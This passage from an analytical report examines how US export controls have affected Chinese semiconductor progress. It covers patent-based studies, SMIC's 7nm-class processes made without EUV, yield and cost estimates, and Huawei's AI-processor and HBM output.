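Even if the controls lead listed Chinese companies to file more patents, the most favourable result for Chinese industry, China's fabs may be no closer to the frontier. A patent applicant has to describe an invention but does not have to show that a factory can use it profitably. Much of the improvement in yield, the share of chips that work, comes from many small adjustments to machines, chemicals and timing. Fabs have good reason to keep these secret, so a fab could double its yield without filing a patent.

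Patent counts in China also respond to policy. Local governments have often paid companies to file patents, and companies file some patents for strategic reasons, such as blocking competitors. Hayakawa and Yang cite earlier research that found Chinese makers of computers and telecoms equipment were particularly prone to strategic patenting during the patent boom of 2007 to 2011. The boom overlaps with the period in which Liu and colleagues measured the response to the 2007 rule.

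A nationwide reward for patenting would bias Liu and colleagues' comparison if restricted companies received more money or tried harder to impress officials, but not if both groups responded to it equally. Liu and colleagues also counted only the patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, and the number of these rose too. This only partly addresses quality, because a granted patent must be new but need not matter commercially.

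Most of the companies in these studies do not make chips. The average listed company in Albertson and colleagues' sample had 637 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, before it was listed. SMIC is far larger. The gap in advanced logic depends on SMIC, Huawei and a few memory makers and toolmakers, but a statistical average can give each of them no more weight than a medium-sized electronics company.

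The most important companies may also react differently from the average. Cao and colleagues found that listing reduced total patent applications by about 15 percent at most companies but had almost no effect on those in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock. Large companies with a long research record can apparently cope better with losing foreign partners. If the same is true of chipmaking, the average result overstates the harm to the companies that matter most.

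Huawei's R&D spending shows how hard it is to estimate the effect of the restrictions on a single large company. According to figures that Hayakawa and Yang cite, Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on R&D in 2018, the year before the US added it to the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. Before the listing, its spending had been growing by about 19 percent a year since 2015. At that rate, it would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022. Few companies can keep up such growth for long, so the shortfall of 45 billion is not a good estimate of the harm. The figures are consistent with the restrictions having raised Huawei's R&D spending, lowered it or left it unchanged.

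These studies also provide little evidence about the tool controls of October 2022. None of the data on research and patents run past 2022, and some end years earlier. Albertson and colleagues have accounts up to 2024, but they require three years of accounts after listing, which excludes the companies added to the Entity List most recently, including the 308 Chinese additions of 2024. They also say that their results do not cover controls on products, which are the main way the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

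Comparisons between Chinese companies miss any effect that the controls had on all of them, including the effects of the EUV block and of any subsidy that Beijing gave the whole industry in response. This is the most fundamental problem with these comparisons, and more recent data would not solve it. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that they would not have detected a change in research common to listed and unlisted companies.

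In the first example, which uses invented numbers, listed companies went from 100 patents to 120 and other companies from 100 to 130, so the estimated effect was −10. Suppose that both groups would have reached only 115 without any controls, and that Beijing's response to the controls explains the rest. The estimate would then be misleading, because the controls and the response together would have raised patents by 5 at listed companies and 15 at the others.

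| | Without controls | With controls | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies on the Entity List | 115 | 120 | +5 |
| Other companies | 115 | 130 | +15 |

The controls raised patenting in both groups, by 20 in total. The estimate of −10 correctly measures the effect on listed companies relative to the others, but it has the opposite sign from the total effect on China. With different numbers, the controls could reduce patenting in both groups while listed companies appeared to benefit.

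Listing some Chinese companies appears to have affected unlisted ones too, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. Cao and colleagues found that patent applications fell by almost 7 percent at unlisted Chinese companies in the same technology fields as important listed ones. Applications also fell in fields that build on the restricted technologies, but rose in the fields those technologies draw on. The rise resembles what Liu and colleagues found among domestic suppliers. *美国实体清单制裁对我国上市公司全要素生产率的同群效应分析*, a Chinese study of publicly traded companies from 2016 to 2022, found that productivity rose among companies in industries that the Entity List had affected. Comparisons with unlisted companies in the same fields therefore understate the harm from listing if Cao and colleagues' result is the better guide, and overstate it if the Chinese study is right.

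## Chips made without EUV

The lack of EUV machines is the clearest case of a denial effect, because Chinese fabs could not turn to another supplier as they did for other tools. SMIC has instead made its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines. Laboratories can measure how fine the features are on a processor taken from a Huawei phone, but they can't tell from the chip what it cost to make or how many faulty ones SMIC threw away.

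### How multi-patterning works

Pitch is the distance from one printed line to the next. A single immersion DUV exposure can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nanometres, but the finest wiring in a 7nm-class chip needs a pitch of about 40. An EUV machine can print that wiring in one exposure. A fab without EUV has two main ways to print it.

One is to split the pattern between two masks, the plates that carry the design. Each mask holds every second line, so its lines are 80 nanometres apart. The fab then takes these steps:

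1. It prints the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh light-sensitive chemical.
3. It lines up the second mask with the existing lines, prints the missing ones between them and etches again.

The third step causes alignment errors. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nanometres wide and the second mask lands 4 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres. Some wires may then touch their neighbours or miss the contacts below them. Finer patterns need three or four masks, each of which can be misaligned.

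The other method, self-aligned patterning, gets several lines out of one exposure. The fab prints temporary ridges 80 nanometres apart and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each ridge, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for every ridge, with the walls 40 nanometres apart. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges gives a pitch of 20 nanometres. This avoids misalignment between neighbouring lines, but a film that is slightly too thick puts the lines in the wrong place. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them where the circuit requires.

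The extra work falls mainly on the dozen or so most critical layers. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as much lithography time per wafer as TSMC. Each extra exposure also requires more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and adds another chance to damage the wafer. If a process would otherwise yield 90 percent, and multi-patterning adds 40 steps that each ruin 1 percent of the chips, the yield falls to about 60 percent.

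Other chipmakers had used multi-patterning to reach 7nm or similar dimensions before SMIC did, however. TSMC's original 7nm process did not use EUV, which TSMC introduced only in a later version, N7+. Intel's 10nm process, which has similar dimensions, did not use EUV either. The lack of EUV became a much more serious handicap at 5nm, because TSMC used EUV for its 5nm process.

### From SMIC's first 7nm chips to N+3

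SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. It began shipping N+1 chips in 2022. In late 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor made on N+2. The Kirin 9010 and 9020 use the same process. N+3 arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

The step to 5nm took longer than some reports had suggested. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC would make 5nm chips for Huawei that year. By November, *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) was reporting that progress had stalled. Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* had also presumed that SMIC made the 5nm processor in a Huawei laptop. A later teardown by the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made it, according to AleksandarK's *Huawei Still Ships 5 nm TSMC Chips in its Laptops*.

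The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how the firm's laboratory cut thin slices through a Kirin 9030 and examined them under an electron microscope. For comparison, the laboratory did the same with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm-class process that uses some EUV.

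| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of a circuit | 228nm | 240nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57nm | 57nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5nm | About 40nm |
| Patterning of that layer | Quadruple | Double |

N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6. SMIC achieved this partly through quadruple patterning and partly through space-saving design. For example, it places electrical contacts directly above the transistor gates, while in N6 they sit to one side. The transistors are well made. Their fins, the thin upright strips that carry current, are taller and narrower than those in N6, which generally gives better control of the current. But the laboratory examined only a few slices, so its measurements of small differences in shape are approximate.

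SMIC needed a more complicated process to reach this density. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or process maturity, although a teardown cannot measure cost directly. They find that the Kirin 9030 performs about as well as Android flagship phones from three years earlier and uses much more power than current rivals. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better designs, so the comparison overstates the manufacturing gap.

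### Is N+3 a 5nm-class process?

Analysts disagree about which node class SMIC's N+3 process belongs to because it falls between two. It is denser than TSMC's N6 but about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5nm process, which holds roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology that is well short of commercial 5nm. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5nm class. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7nm process.

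N+3 is closer to 7nm than to 5nm in density, which is a better guide than any single dimension. People who call it 5nm-class can point to individual features, such as the pitch of its lowest wiring layer, which is finer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest laptop processors. Those processors use Intel's far more advanced 18A process, which carries power through the back of the chip. That leaves more room for signals on the front, so Intel doesn't need such fine wiring there.

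Whether a process is labelled 5nm affects forecasts of when China will catch up. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, calculated that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining a quarter of a year per node. He based this June 2025 calculation on Huawei having reached 5nm, but six months later his own firm, TechInsights, found that SMIC's newest process was not yet equivalent to commercial 5nm.

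SMIC can probably go further with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5nm. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to be slower and more expensive than the last one. An N+5 process might reach 163.6 million if SMIC also moved power wiring to the back of the chip. TSMC's N3P, an improved 3nm process, already has about 224 million, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead in density through 2030.

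### Huawei's phone chips since 2020

Before the controls, Huawei had access to the world's best chip manufacturing. According to CSIS, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7nm processors in late 2018, and TSMC made the chips for both. Huawei was also among the first customers for TSMC's 5nm process, which it used for the Kirin 9000 in 2020. Then the foreign direct product rule cut it off from TSMC. Huawei bought processors for its flagship phones from the American company Qualcomm, but the controls limited it to versions without 5G.

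| Huawei chip | Released | Process | Transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | 2020 | TSMC 5nm | About 138 million |
| Kirin 9000S | 2023 | SMIC N+2 | About 93 million |
| Kirin 9030 | 2025 | SMIC N+3 | About 113 million |

The densities are for the processes rather than the individual chips, and the N+2 figure is a rough estimate from its cell size. Five years after the Kirin 9000, Huawei's newest chip still used a less dense process. Huawei also cut the number of cores for AI tasks from three in the Kirin 9000 to two on N+2, probably because the lower density left less space, before returning to three on N+3.

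The table shows how losing access to TSMC affected Huawei, not a decline in Chinese manufacturing, because the 2020 chip was made in Taiwan. SMIC was still making 14nm chips that year, so Chinese fabs have since advanced by more than a node class, even though Huawei's processors went backwards. If the United States had never restricted Huawei, the company would probably be using TSMC's 3nm process today, which is about twice as dense as N+3. That is a large denial effect for Huawei, but counting it as lost progress at SMIC would wrongly credit a Chinese fab with TSMC's capabilities.

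Huawei now hopes to get around the limits of SMIC's process by stacking. Its LogicFolding design splits a processor's logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so signals can travel a short distance between the dies instead of a longer one across the chip. SMIC makes the first such processor, the Kirin 2026, on the same process as the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei says the new chip has 55 percent higher transistor density and 30 percent shorter wires than the 9030 Pro, and uses 41 percent less power for the same performance (Deng, 2026, *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*).

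Huawei published those figures in July, before the chip's planned launch in the Mate 90 phones in autumn 2026. *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, from techsoda, cautions that the real test will be performance in everyday use and yields in mass production.

The 55 percent gain in density counts the transistors in both layers but only the area that the stack takes up. Neither layer has finer features than before. Two full layers need twice as much processed silicon, so a 55 percent gain would mean more silicon for each transistor. A fault in either die or in the bond between them can also ruin the whole chip. TSMC's customers can stack chips too. Huawei plans to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, while Ahmad and Wagner, counting the same way, get 460 million for an AI processor that the American company AMD planned for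 2026. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's AI processors to use LogicFolding until 2030.

Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, similarly holds that advanced packaging in general can improve a chip's performance but cannot fully replace EUV (Kuo, 2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*). Zeiss has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic of stacking supports it. LogicFolding can give Huawei better products without advancing SMIC's process.

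### Where the cost and yield figures come from

Articles about SMIC often repeat that its 5nm chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that yields are as low as 20 percent. The price premium comes from a February 2024 Financial Times article, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Three people close to Chinese chip designers told the newspaper that SMIC charged this premium for both 5nm and 7nm products, and the article put SMIC's 7nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. SMIC did not ship N+3, its 5nm-class process, until more than a year and a half later, so the 5nm price cannot have reflected experience of volume production.

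The figures changed as people repeated them. In March 2025 the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities projected a 50 percent higher price for SMIC's 5nm process and a yield of around 30 percent, compared with over 90 percent at TSMC, according to a Korean news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. In *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, T0@st relayed a social media summary of Kiwoom's work that described the higher price as a higher cost. The American Enterprise Institute then cited T0@st's article for both the 40 to 50 percent and the 20 percent, but the article does not contain the 20 percent figure.

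The 20 percent figure may have come from reports about the Ascend 910B, a large Huawei AI processor made on SMIC's 7nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted that the yield was so low. It guessed that 20 percent of the chips were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the others as slower versions. If so, the figure is the share of 7nm AI chips that were flawless and doesn't measure 5nm yield.

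Newer estimates of 7nm yield are considerably higher. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, LaPedus quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60 to 70 percent in 2025, up from less than 40 percent at its launch in late 2023. In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li cite an early 2025 Financial Times report that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next AI processor, had a yield of nearly 40 percent, with a target of 60 percent. The 910C's reported yield is hard to interpret because a later teardown found TSMC dies in the processor. There is no comparable public figure for N+3.

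Estimates of yield also differ because chips differ in size. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)

Reports of 65 percent and 20 percent yields could both be accurate if they refer to chips of different sizes, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor about 400, and each logic die in the 910C about 665. With the same number of defects per unit area, a process that yields 65 percent at 140 square millimetres would yield about 29 percent at 400 and 13 percent at 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 works for phone chips but that its yields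 would be too low for much larger data-centre chips.

### What a working chip costs

The next table uses illustrative inputs to show how much the cost per working chip depends on yield. In it, a TSMC wafer costs $10,000, a SMIC wafer costs 45 percent more, and each holds 400 phone chips.

| | Wafer cost | Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $10,000 | 90% | 360 | $28 |
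| SMIC, recent 7nm estimate | $14,500 | 65% | 260 | $56 |
| SMIC, Kiwoom's 5nm projection | $14,500 | 30% | 120 | $121 |
| SMIC, lowest figure in circulation | $14,500 | 20% | 80 | $181 |

With these inputs, a SMIC chip costs 2 to 6.5 times as much as a TSMC chip. The range comes entirely from the yield, the least certain input.

The calculation may also count the same loss twice. It treats 45 percent as the extra cost of processing a wafer, but the original figure was a difference in price, and Kiwoom's analyst attributed the higher price to SMIC's low yield. If the price already includes the cost of the faulty chips, a working chip from SMIC costs its customer only 40 to 50 percent more. But if SMIC's yield were a third of TSMC's, that alone would triple the cost of each working chip, and SMIC could not cover its costs at that price. So either the yield is higher than that, or SMIC and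 the Chinese government are absorbing a loss.

Some of the extra cost has causes other than the lack of EUV. TSMC has been making 7nm chips since 2018 and has had years to find and remove sources of defects. SMIC would have had lower yields in its first years even with identical machines. It has also lacked American engineers and some American tools since October 2022. SMIC's yield rose from less than 40 percent to 60 or 70 percent in about two years, which suggests that inexperience was a large part of the original problem.

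### Would SMIC have come second to TSMC?

Christopher Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, makes the boldest claim about what SMIC could have done with EUV. In his scenario, a fleet of EUV machines and more state money make SMIC second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. He cites older types of chips as a precedent, because China could buy the tools it needed to make them and its expansion has reduced the profits Western companies can expect. He also thinks better tools would have helped CXMT make HBM, which would have removed another limit on Chinese AI processors.

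Without export controls, SMIC would almost certainly have bought its first EUV machine, since it had already ordered it. The rest of the scenario is less certain, because Samsung and Intel had more EUV machines on order than SMIC in 2018 and still struggled. Intel did not begin volume production with EUV until 2023, and Samsung began much earlier but had trouble with yield. SemiAnalysis found that identical processor cores had about the same performance and power use in Huawei's Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on its N+2 process without EUV, and in a 2022 Qualcomm chip made on Samsung's 4nm-class process.

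That comparison suggests that SMIC would probably have used EUV competently, since its engineers got results from DUV that Samsung barely improved on with EUV. It also suggests that SMIC might have gained little from EUV, as Samsung did despite owning the machines for years. The comparison covers only one small core, and SemiAnalysis attributes part of the result to good yield at SMIC and poor yield at Samsung. TD Cowen's estimate of SMIC's yield at launch is less favorable, at under 40 percent.

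Miller's claim, however, is about the number of AI chips, and second place in that market is not very hard to reach. TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's most advanced AI processors, which leaves relatively little for Samsung and Intel. With a few dozen EUV machines, state money and the orders that Huawei could no longer place with TSMC, SMIC could have passed both in volume without a better process than either. Miller's scenario is therefore plausible as a forecast of volume, but it is weaker evidence about how many years SMIC would have trailed TSMC.

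### The delay in years

The lack of EUV probably caused little delay at 7nm. SMIC sold its first 7nm chips four years after TSMC, a lag no worse than its lag at 14nm, and TSMC hadn't needed EUV for its first 7nm chips either.

The delay at 5nm depends on the baseline and on which SMIC process counts as 5nm-class. TSMC began making 5nm chips in 2020, and the baseline dates in the table are that date plus the fast, steady and slow lags. The table compares them with N+3, which arrived in late 2025, and N+4, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in an AI processor in late 2028.

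| Baseline | SMIC reaches 5nm without the controls | Delay if N+3 counts | Delay if only N+4 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (2–3 years behind TSMC) | 2022–23 | 2–3 years | 5–6 years |
| Steady (4–5 years) | 2024–25 | 0–1 year | 3–4 years |
| Slow (6–7 years) | 2026–27 | None | 1–2 years |

N+3 has not reached the density of TSMC's 5nm process, so the third column understates the delay. The last column probably overstates it, because Huawei used N+3 in a phone before using it in an AI processor and may do the same with N+4 in 2027. The slow baseline does not fit a scenario in which SMIC has EUV well, but the record of Samsung and Intel is a reason not to rely on the fast baseline alone. The delay at 5nm is therefore roughly one to five years, with three as a reasonable central estimate.

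Those three years are the net effect of all the controls on tools. The October 2022 rules account for some of the delay. Without Huawei's orders, SMIC might never have built such an expensive process, in which case it would be further behind.

No one can yet estimate the delay at 3nm. Even the projected N+5 process would be about a quarter less dense than TSMC's N3P, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If SMIC would have reached 3nm by now without the controls, the delay grows by a year every year until SMIC gets EUV or finds a substitute.

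## Production volumes of advanced logic and memory

SMIC can make 7nm-class chips, but Chinese companies that want AI processors also need it to make enough of them. SMIC, CXMT and Huawei publish very little about their output of advanced chips, so analysts have to estimate it from the equipment these companies own, the size of their chips and reports about yield.

### How to estimate output

An AI processor needs both logic dies and HBM, so whichever is scarcer limits output:

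working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

processors = (the smaller of the number the logic dies allow and the number the memory dies allow) × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of processors that still work after assembly.

The table applies this to a year's production of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI believes that the version shipping in 2026 has two logic dies and four HBM stacks, each eight dies high. The calculation uses illustrative figures of 10,000 wafers a month from SMIC to Huawei and 500 dies per memory wafer. The logic yield is the yield expected on 400-square-millimetre dies from a process that yields 65 percent on phone chips. The memory yield is the middle of the range that sources gave Reuters for CXMT's newest HBM.

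| | Logic (SMIC) | Memory (CXMT) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 500 |
| Yield | 29% | 25% |
| Working dies | 5.0 million | 11.3 million |
| Huawei's share | 5.0 million | 8.4 million (75%) |
| Dies per processor | 2 | 32 |
| Processors before packaging | 2.5 million | 264,000 |
| Processors at 80% packaging yield | 2.0 million | 211,000 |

Huawei could make about 211,000 processors. Memory limits this number, so doubling CXMT's yield would double it, while more logic wafers would not raise it. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which includes memory from XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, gives about 240,000.

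Estimates of memory wafer production depend heavily on assumptions about timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, or 360,000 over a full year. Epoch AI's estimate is a quarter of that because it treats 30,000 as the rate in December and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished processor. Logic wafers can take even longer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months from starting a wafer at SMIC to finishing an Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

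### How many AI processors does Huawei make?

According to AI Frontiers, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for SemiAnalysis, calls that figure far too low and estimates 805,000. The American Enterprise Institute reports 800,000 shipments for 2025 and a target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives the same target, quoting unnamed people.

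| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | AI chips Huawei would produce | 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | Processors, with dies from TSMC and SMIC | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with CXMT's HBM alone |
| American Enterprise Institute | Processors shipped in 2025, dies in 2026 | 800,000 | 1.6 million dies |
| Epoch AI | Processors, with memory from all sources | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

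Huawei's 910C and 950 processors each use two logic dies, so the projected 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 processors. Gulf News also notes that the projection includes dies Huawei already had in stock, so SMIC would not have to make all of them in 2026. For these reasons, the 1.6 million dies do not represent a doubling of output.

Epoch AI's 1.5 million is the most useful figure for 2026 because it distinguishes processors by their memory. It is a median estimate, and the mix is uncertain:

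- 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use a slower type of memory instead of HBM.
- 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Patel and colleagues forecast far fewer because they assumed Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei instead got around part of the HBM shortage by designing the 950PR, a less versatile processor intended for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, when memory speed matters less. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

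Processor counts understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million processors in 2026, about four times Huawei's output. Measured by computing power, Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million of its older H100s and Huawei's to about 880,000, less than 4 percent as much.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei obtained TSMC dies through a shell company called Sophgo. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million of 7nm wafers this way in 2024. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, while AI Frontiers puts it at more than two million. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, although the American Enterprise Institute describes these wafers as imports from before the sanctions.

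That stock was large enough to supply every Ascend processor in the SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025. Of the 805,000 processors in 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. If the rest were single-die 910Bs, Huawei needed about 1.5 million dies that year. Most of the 507,000 processors in 2024 were 910Bs, so that year's processors needed fewer than 800,000 dies. The total for both years is at most about 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth of the processors failed in packaging. The shipment figures alone therefore don't show that SMIC made any of the dies, although it made some.

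Estimates of SMIC's share are not much help either. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is hard to reconcile with their calculation, in the same analysis, that all the available logic dies would have supported only 1.175 million processors that year.

Counting TSMC's dies as Chinese output makes the controls look less effective than they were. Suppose that Chinese fabs would have made enough dies for a million processors in 2025 without the controls, and that SMIC actually made a quarter of the dies in the 800,000 processors Huawei shipped. SMIC then made enough for 200,000 processors, so the controls reduced Chinese output by 800,000 processors. Counting TSMC's dies would put the reduction at only 200,000. It would also hide two years of delay if SMIC does not make enough dies for 800,000 processors until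 2027, because China would appear to have reached that volume in 2025. SMIC's 200,000 in this example matches Lutnick's figure. He may have meant domestic production only, but AI Frontiers' account does not make this clear.

TSMC may still be helping Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI dies.

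### Why HBM may now be the tighter limit

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Including earlier purchases and those from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

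Chinese producers are not ready to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Two people told Reuters in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation of HBM. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

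Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high. Huawei sells processors with its own brand of HBM but does not name the manufacturer. If the memory comes from abroad, counting it as Chinese would repeat the mistake of counting TSMC's dies as Chinese.

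CXMT is much closer to the leaders in ordinary memory. It had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. HBM starts with similar dies, but the manufacturer must thin them, etch thousands of vertical holes through them, fill the holes with copper and bond the dies into a stack. One bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack.

The controls make some of these steps harder. Epoch AI lists the tools for filling the holes as controlled, but most bonding and alignment tools as uncontrolled. American tools for etching the holes are restricted, but Tokyo Electron's are not. According to Patel and colleagues, the best bonding machines for HBM3 are restricted, but CXMT can use older, slower ones at little extra cost. CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, but Micron made its first HBM3E without them, so the lack of EUV does not explain a 25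 percent yield. Tool controls have probably slowed CXMT's HBM, though the evidence is weaker than for SMIC's 5nm-class logic.

The ban on buying foreign HBM has a more direct effect. It reduces the number of AI processors Huawei can assemble but doesn't reduce CXMT's manufacturing capability. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei's output would have been 1.175 million processors in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than five million in 2026 instead of 300,000. The five million figure is an upper limit rather than a realistic counterfactual, because that many 910Cs would need about 40 million HBM stacks, three times China's stockpile, and HBM is scarce worldwide. The 300,000 forecast also now looks much too low.

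If HBM supply limited Huawei's processor output in 2026, giving SMIC an EUV machine would have improved the processors but hardly increased their number. An analyst who attributes the whole processor shortage to the tool controls, and again to the HBM ban, counts the same loss twice.

### Other reasons for a slow ramp

Some of the shortage would exist without the controls. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese news report, reports that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. If the 950PR has no HBM, as Epoch AI thinks, a shortage of HBM cannot fully explain that increase. The article also cites Micron's chief executive, who expects memory to stay scarce beyond 2027. Because a worldwide shortage raises prices everywhere, the sign of a control's effect is a rise in Chinese prices relative to those in other countries. Reuters'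 sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost Chinese companies several times more, which is good evidence of a denial effect.

CXMT is also new to HBM, which SK Hynix has made since 2013, so comparing SK Hynix's 70 percent yield with CXMT's 20 to 30 percent overstates the effect of the controls. A better comparison would use each company's yield after the same number of months in production. If inexperience is the main problem, CXMT's yield should rise about as fast as its competitors' did. Yield should instead level off early if the main problem is lack of access to restricted tools, with most losses at the steps that need them. SMIC's 7nm yield has risen a lot, which fits ordinary learning. But a fab that waits eight months for finished processors also learns more slowly from its mistakes, and multi-patterning accounts for some of that wait.

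Chinese companies have also invested heavily in mature nodes, the older processes used for cars and appliances. In his Senate testimony, *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) argues that China would probably have expanded its capacity massively anyway, but that the controls shifted its purchases towards older technology. SMIC's continued expansion of its advanced lines, and the competition among customers for them, suggest that advanced capacity is scarce rather than that SMIC simply prefers mature chips. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, wants 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

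However, SMIC chooses how to divide its advanced wafers. Patel and colleagues say it gives relatively few to Ascend because phone processors are smaller, have better yields and make more business sense. Low output of AI processors in 2024 and 2025 therefore resulted partly from a commercial decision, though the controls contributed to the poor yields that influenced that decision.

Buyers' preference for Nvidia could also have held back Huawei's output. In 2024 China legally imported about a million Nvidia processors designed for its market, according to AI Frontiers. If weak demand were the limit, Huawei would have unsold processors and would cut prices whenever Nvidia's were available, whereas if supply were the limit, it would sell everything it made. By 2026 Nvidia's chief executive had said that the company's share of the Chinese market was zero, and *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026)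 reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend was outselling Nvidia there. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the quoted price of Huawei's 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months. Preference for Nvidia therefore cannot explain the shortage in 2026, but it may have reduced Huawei's orders and slowed its expansion in earlier years.

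### What the installed DUV machines can produce

The American Enterprise Institute argues that the several hundred DUV machines already in China can almost certainly print millions of advanced logic dies in 2026. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, each able to expose 275 wafers an hour:

90 machines × 275 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours = 217 million exposures a year

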